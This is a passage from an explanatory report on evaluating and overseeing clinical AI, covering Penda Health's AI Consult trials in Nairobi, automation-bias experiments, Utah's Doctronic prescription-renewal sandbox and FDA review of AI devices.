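MASAI tested whether one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most women. None of these studies compared programmes that waited for a committee to review such evidence before making a change with programmes that did not wait, so they don't show whether this review leaves women better off.

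Whether the committee's caution has harmed or helped women depends on which results apply to the UK. If MASAI's results apply, AI would find about 2,900 more cancers a year among 2.1 million screenings, some of them harmless, and waiting has delayed those diagnoses. But waiting has protected women if a programme would otherwise have bought software like the product tested in Derby, because more of them would have gone home with a missed cancer.

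The committee may have improved the research. The University of Glasgow says GEMINI's findings address several of the evidence gaps that the committee identified. The committee was not responsible for MASAI, which began recruiting in April 2021, before the consultation had finished.

EDITH's results will test the committee's independence, because Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's two chief investigators, sits on the committee and chairs its research and methodology group (UK NSC, 2026 minutes). Her expertise is useful there, but she should not help judge her own trial. The committee could also publish, before any results arrive, the largest increase in interval cancers it would accept. EDITH's registration sets limits for detection and recalls but none for interval cancers, and anyone who sets one after seeing the data can pick a limit that the trial meets.

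## An AI second opinion in Nairobi clinics, and how well clinicians catch AI errors

In MASAI, the software scored each mammogram before any radiologist read it. At Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, a clinician first writes down a diagnosis or a prescription. A language model then comments on it, and the clinician has to judge whether the comment is right.

Penda's 16 clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice instead of a medical degree. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

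### How AI Consult works

Penda built its tool, AI Consult, into the electronic record that staff fill in during each visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a key field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and details of Penda's clinics. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average:

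- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinical officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. A message covers the screen until the clinical officer acknowledges it.

The clinical officer has the final say and can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. Obong'o and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that the first version ran only when someone pressed a button and picked one of four prompts. Staff used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

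The two checks are not fully independent, because the model receives only what the clinical officer types. If she doesn't ask about chest pain, or doesn't record the answer, the model has no information about it to check.

### The trial that followed patients

The best evidence on AI Consult comes from a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and six Kenyan family doctors then decided whose treatment had failed. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or coming to harm, for instance through a missed diagnosis. Neither the callers nor the doctors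 knew which patients' clinical officers had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool prevents treatment failures. The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult to one more.

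The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, because the two groups saw different mixes of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinical officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, those with AI saw 90 and those without it saw 585.

As in PRAIM, an uneven mix can make a tool look worse than it is. Adjustment can correct for this, but with fewer than 200 failures, the adjusted figure depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker support than it sounds.

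The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. It was also far too small to compare serious events. Seventeen patients without AI Consult and 14 with it went to hospital or died, and a trial comparing such events would need more than 100,000 patients. The researchers call the tool safe in the paper's abstract, but acknowledge in the discussion that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

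Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It began four days after an earlier Penda rollout ended, so some clinical officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult already and learned from it. Penda also has regular audits and feedback, so it has less room for improvement than a typical clinic.

Such a trial may not detect real individual successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her notice a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. If AI Consult helped one patient in 5,000 this way, the trial's AI group would have included about one such patient.

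The trial comes close to external review. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome programme in Nairobi and British universities did much of the work. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. Ethics committees and county authorities approved the trial, and a safety board could recommend stopping it. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit.

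### The earlier study by Penda and OpenAI

Reviews of patients' records have been more favourable to AI Consult. In the trial, the panel of family doctors rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. An earlier study by Korom and colleagues reported fewer errors with AI Consult in the same clinics.

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covered 106 clinical officers and, according to its abstract, 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing about the tool. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

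The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Many of the illnesses would clear up anyway, and some errors, such as leaving out advice to the patient, rarely matter within a week.

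Patients' later behaviour is also a poor guide to quality. Patients who raters judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients go elsewhere when they don't get the medicine they expect.

When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error. The raters also judged care from the notes. By the end, clinical officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters, compared with 490), so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

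In February, when Penda had trained staff but done little else to encourage use, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. At first, clinical officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as those who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed some staff to coach their colleagues, discussed successful cases in training sessions and showed clinical officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

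This suggests that active support matters, but the coaching may not be the only cause, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its prompts in the first weeks. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which could be another reason it found so little effect.

Two deaths during the study show why clinicians need to see the AI's alerts. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in the group without AI, where the software ran in the background and produced several red alerts that were not shown to the clinician. An infant with low oxygen died after a visit in the AI group, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. The reviewers thought both deaths were potentially preventable, but they knew the outcomes when they judged the cases.

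The study was not independent. OpenAI paid for it, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, and most of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

### When reviewers have seen the patient

An experiment in Nigeria shows how ratings based on notes can mislead. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. Community health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic next examined and treated the patient, then compared the two plans without knowing which was the revision. The comparison includes only 491 patients because a software error had initially put the original plan first every time.

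Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback helped. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more disease.

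The health workers were poor at telling good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They followed recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than chance would predict.

These results come from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The health workers knew their plans would not determine anyone's treatment, which may have made them less careful. In 77% of cases, they said they would normally have referred the patient to a doctor. Still, the study casts doubt on using better notes as evidence of better care, in Nairobi as well as Kano.

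### Which advice clinicians follow

In the Nairobi trial, the doctors' panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. They therefore did not fully follow at least 723 sound alerts. The panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, so ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice.

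A review of the first, button-operated version found that clinicians acted on harmful advice more often. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked Kenyan doctors to examine 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinical officers had used the tool. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinical officers fully adopted 25 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and did not act on the other 48 (42%). The researchers found no patient harmed as a result.

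The researchers also calculate that clinical officers acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. This probably exaggerates how readily they followed bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinical officer had already chosen. The officer was then counted as adopting the advice just for leaving the plan unchanged. Such cases are still worrying, because someone who has made a mistake is badly placed to notice that the software has made the same one.

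### The arithmetic of a human check

A simple formula shows how much a clinician's review can achieve. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the clinician catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the clinician catches 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. The clinician corrects 30 of them and misses 20. She also introduces errors into 19 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 39 errors, so the error rate falls only from 5% to 3.9%.

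Correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a small w adds substantially to the final error. Halving w to 1% would lower the final error to 2.95%, and raising d from 60% to 80% instead would lower it to about the same level (2.9%).

The check reduces errors only if e is greater than w/(d + w), which is about 3.2% here. For a more accurate AI, the same clinician makes the results worse:

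| AI's error rate | Error rate after the check (d = 60%, w = 2%) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.4% |

A clinician who changes right and wrong AI outputs equally often will add more errors than she removes whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and she changed 30% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, the final error rate would be 32%.

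The formula counts all errors equally, but preventing one death outweighs causing three unnecessary blood tests. It also assumes that the AI's output takes effect unless someone changes it, as with a draft report or a risk score. AI Consult only gives advice, so a clinical officer who ignores a correct alert keeps her own plan, which may or may not be wrong.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong AI

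Researchers can measure how well clinicians catch AI errors by deliberately adding errors to the AI's advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with inserted errors on three of the six. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 7.3 to 20.7).

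Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the doctors did equally well on the rest, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so that much training does not eliminate automation bias.

Two experiments from 2023 found similar effects with older kinds of AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

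| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give rough values for the formula. For the very experienced group, which had only five radiologists, d is 45.5% and w is 17.7%. If 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as in those 40 mammograms, this group's final error rate would be 28.7%, barely better than the suggestions alone. Inexperienced readers would do worse than the suggestions, at 38.3%. In practice, w would probably be lower, because neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart and a disagreement between them need not mean a missed cancer.

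Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether AI explanations help clinicians. They showed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US hospitals. Without AI, participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

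Some participants also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 points without the image, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors planted in an experiment are far more common than an approved product's errors should be, and participants cannot examine a patient or harm anyone. Clinicians at work may be more careful because someone could get hurt, or less careful because they stop expecting a wrong output after hundreds of correct ones.

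Better AI does not automatically solve this problem. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did better than the doctors with or without it. In the formula's terms, those doctors either wrongly rejected correct suggestions or never asked the right questions.

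### What a useful check needs

A clinician can do little about e, which depends on the developer and whoever tests the product. Improving d and w takes time, independent information and authority, which are also among the conditions for meaningful oversight.

In Penda's 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If that difference were typical, 1,000 visits a day would take about 57 more hours of work. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, which may mean that clinical officers had become faster or that they were reading the alerts less carefully.

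Independent information is information the AI did not have, such as the patient's appearance. A radiologist who sees only the same image as the software has less of it, as does a doctor who sees only the software's summary of a long record.

Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a fluent AI account of a case may narrow a doctor's thinking if she reads it before forming her own view, and that consulting AI afterwards may better preserve independent judgement. AI Consult largely follows that order, because clinical officers write down their own assessment first.

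More information may not improve a second opinion much. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the language model the symptoms the doctor recorded instead of those the health worker recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the two care plans.

Clinicians need real as well as formal authority to overrule the software. Xu and colleagues distinguish formal responsibility for a decision from the ability to intervene on a particular output. Penda's clinical officers had both, but Penda also ranked them by how often they left a red alert unresolved, which puts pressure on them to agree with the software. Independent raters found no diagnostic error in 54% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. A clinical officer who rightly overruled such an alert was counted the same in the ranking as one who carelessly ignored it. Penda could avoid this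 by having a doctor review a sample of unresolved alerts each month and counting only the unjustified ones. Clinicians would also learn which of their overrides had been mistakes, which should help to lower w.

### Whether routine AI use weakens the check

A clinician's ability to catch errors may also change after months of working with AI. The most widely discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI.

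The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

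Doctors may have come to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. But the study compared different patients at different times, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have had a heavier workload in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. There were 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI.

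The results with AI are another reason for caution, because doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed the software's help within three months. A change in patients or workload would lower both later figures, though the drop from 28.4% to the figure with AI is small enough to be chance.

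Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have paid less attention on days when they worked without the software's usual prompts, and a reminder or a few weeks without AI might restore their performance. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence on deskilling as early-stage, and most of it comes from studies that did not follow clinicians over time.

Penda's data suggest the opposite. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the software's first response to at least one field was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinical officers who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, but the clinical officers may only have learned to write notes that trigger fewer red responses.

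Penda could test whether clinical officers retain what they learn from the AI tool. It would hide the alerts from a random half of its experienced users for a month and have doctors independently examine some of their patients. If the officers without alerts made fewer errors than colleagues who had never used the tool, they would have retained some of what they learned. A similar test in colonoscopy would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it.

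## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In a trial that began in Utah in January 2026, software renews patients' existing prescriptions. It comes from Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The software makes the decision and a doctor checks it, whereas at Penda's clinics the software comments on a decision that a clinical officer has already made. At first, the doctor checks the decision before the patient gets the medicine. If the trial goes as planned, doctors will later check only a sample of cases, after the patients have received their medicine.

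Utah can allow this because a 2024 state law set up a regulatory sandbox, which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs. In a sandbox, regulators agree not to enforce particular rules against a company for a limited time, in return for safeguards and data. Lawmakers can then see how a product works before they change the law for everyone. The office's earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to Mondaq's *Utah Approves AI For Prescription Refill Process*.

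### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the trial. Both sides signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids.

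An attached list names 192 permitted drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says pain management drugs are excluded too, but the signed list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate.

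A patient first proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) describes a reporter's attempt to renew a normally eligible prescription, which the software refused before sending the reporter to a video chat.

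State law reserves prescribing for licensed people, so Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law. For example, unlike a telehealth doctor, the software does not have to keep a medical record that the patient can obtain, although Doctronic must log each decision for review. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

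### Review before, after and by sample

The agreement sets out three phases. The last column gives the highest rate of serious errors that would still be compatible with finding none.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has issued the renewal | 0.3% |
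| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, after issue | Depends on the number sampled |

Doctronic must also report to the state every month on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agreed with the software. It must tell the state about any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

Published accounts of the trial's phases differ. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The agreement and the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) both give the figure as 250 patients in total. The drug list has nine categories, so Fortune's version would mean up to 2,250 reviews. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes review of a 10% sample, but the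 agreement requires review of every case.

The agreement is also vague about when Doctronic may move from one phase to the next. It lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which it later allowed to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

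### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is roughly:

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. Fortune reports that Doctronic thought tens of thousands of patients might use the service in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors. If the first phase finds no serious errors, the system is unlikely to be very dangerous, but a system that seriously harms one patient in 200 would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

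The limit is much weaker for individual drugs. If 2% of patients take an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), the first 250 include only five such patients. The rule of three does not work for so few cases, but by the exact formula, five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Fortune's version, with 250 cases per category, would be much safer for these patients.

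The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctor notices every serious error and that the software stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful. In the published results, doctors judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss problems that depended on information it had failed to collect. Doctronic also plans to keep adjusting the software, and the agreement does not require the count to restart after a change.

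In the third phase, sampling can estimate the error rate but protects few individual patients. If 10 of a month's 2,000 renewals contain a serious error, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 65%. Most of the 10 patients would get no review. The state could raise the chance of catching a serious error without adding reviews by having doctors check every anticoagulant renewal and very few renewals of allergy tablets.

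### Who answers when no doctor has looked

Suppose that in the third phase the software renews an anticoagulant for a woman who recently started taking ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding. She bleeds badly before any doctor has seen her case.

A patient harmed by a renewal error can sue Doctronic, because its agreement with Utah leaves patients' legal remedies intact, but it is less clear what she would have to prove. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says the courts haven't worked out liability for such errors, mostly because no one has brought them such a case.

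Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. An insurer could become a useful overseer because it loses money when the software makes mistakes and can raise the premium or demand changes. But while the company advertised this cover, it told patients in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office objected in its May memorandum and proposed removing the disclaimer altogether and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that officials prepared for the medical board, lists updated liability terms among the later improvements.

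Although the renewal would still carry a doctor's name, under the agreement the licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only role in a renewal is being its named prescriber. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it removes the doctor's main reason to worry about how well the software works. The protection does not block lawsuits, and it arguably doesn't cover a doctor who reviews a renewal and carelessly approves it, because that doctor did more than serve as the named prescriber.

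The state takes on almost no financial risk, because Doctronic has to cover any claims against the two agencies that signed the agreement. The agreement also says that Utah does not endorse the product. Officials answer mainly to the legislature, which receives their findings.

This leaves the pharmacist as the only licensed professional sure to handle every renewal. The pharmacist will know that it came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. But the waivers do not mention pharmacists, so their ordinary duties presumably still apply, and they may have less information about the patient than the software has.

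### The first results

In May, the state published results from the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

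At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would want more information on about 65 of them before approving those renewals. Most of those 65 may be fine, so the figure is not a count of patients harmed. However, 91% is well below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, if the two agreements count disagreements in the same way.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of all cases that at least one of two doctors approved. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so this review could only raise the score. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the total. In its slides, the state makes a better comparison, reporting that doctors agree with the software as often as they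 agree with each other.

All of these figures come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small number of cases. The state has started an independent review, but the agreement rates were published before it produced any results.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises a still higher figure, 99.2% agreement with doctors on treatment plans. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which did not test renewals. In the same study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases.

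About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that an outside team had tried to make the system misbehave and had found potential vulnerabilities. The Office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are reassuring because controlled substances are the drugs people have most reason to trick the system into supplying. The claim about typical users is less reassuring, since someone trying to deceive the system is not a typical user.

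Neither the state nor the company has published patient outcomes. According to the same page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the Office lacked robust evidence of benefit. Harm could go unreported, because a patient who has a stroke may never connect it with a renewal two months earlier, and the agreement does not require follow-up calls like those researchers made in the Nairobi trial. Both the Office and Doctronic cite an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. To show that the service reduces that number, they would first have to show that its users take their medicines more reliably than similar patients without it, but the agreement does not provide for a comparison group.

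### The medical board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every renewal requires clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians and its Utah chapter also wrote to the board with concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

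The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and that medical professionals had vetted it before launch. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory. The doctor's review is a good argument for the safety of the current phase, but the board was worried about what happens when that review stops.

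The board's members had more success with their concerns about particular drugs. Two weeks later, in its memorandum, the Office addressed such concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring recent laboratory results and regular doctor's visits for patients on certain anticoagulants. It proposed similar conditions for steroids and a diuretic. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. According to the state's slides, one drug, presumably flecainide, has since come off the list.

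In the memorandum, the Office also considered whether to require Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has supplied, but not that a patient's kidneys are failing or that a specialist has told her to stop taking one of those drugs. The Office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It still decided against a strict requirement, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and could lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline.

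That compromise is reasonable while a doctor reviews every case, but it is harder to defend once reviews happen after the prescription is renewed. A patient who declines both options could then receive a drug even though neither a doctor nor the software has seen a recent test result.

### Expansion before the outcomes are known

Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service, far below the company's hopes, or the state had kept full review in place longer than the agreement requires. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says doctors were still approving every renewal. Going by the signature dates, the agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October. The agreement permits one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state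 has granted it.

Utah has approved more pilots. In October it announced one with August AI, which will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this agreement has clearer liability terms, better access to medical records and outside evaluation, three areas where critics had faulted the Doctronic pilot. In another pilot, Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for pelvic health.

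The third new pilot goes further than renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla Health's software may prescribe certain acne medicines, under supervision that loosens in stages. Mello, who now sits on the state's advisory group for health care AI, had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use of AI quickly leads to larger ones. Acne creams are a cautious start, but Utah took this step before it had any outcome data from the renewals.

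Doctronic's founders hope to expand into new prescriptions for low-risk problems and some injectable drugs, and they have talked to regulators in Arizona. The company says Texas and Wyoming have sandboxes similar to Utah's. Another state that copied Utah's agreement could improve it cheaply by setting numerical pass marks, restarting the count after major software changes, and having doctors from outside the company review the cases.

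## What regulators review before and after a device reaches patients

Utah could relax its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but federal law determines whether clinical software is a medical device. Manufacturers usually need the FDA's permission to sell software that counts as a device, but hospitals can start using other clinical software before any regulator has reviewed it. In *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, Golshani and Joseph (2026) count 1,430 authorisations of AI devices up to December 2025. The FDA granted 331 of them in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year before 2015.

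### How the FDA clears an AI device

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. Suppose a company builds software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. It states the intended use, such as helping radiologists find nodules in adults, and names an older nodule detector with the same use. If the new software works differently, the FDA asks whether the difference raises new questions about safety. The FDA also reviews performance data, which may come entirely from old scans with known diagnoses, and the company doesn't have to show that patients did better.

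FDA reviewers are external, but they rely mainly on the manufacturer's data. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, also point out that weak evidence for a predicate can carry over to every later device that relies on it. If the FDA accepted each new device with a sensitivity up to two percentage points below its predicate's, the fifth successor could be ten points below the original, even though no single comparison would show a drop of more than two points.

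Two other routes require more of manufacturers. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through De Novo review, where the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, took this route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

Developers often want to retrain a model after clearance, but a major change normally needs a new application. A company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. For the nodule detector, the plan might allow yearly retraining if the new version still finds 90% of the nodules in a fixed set of scans and does no worse in any age group. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Patients get improvements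 sooner, but the quality of the original plan matters a lot because the company runs the tests itself.

### Decision support outside device review

Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, the agency explains how it interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four conditions:

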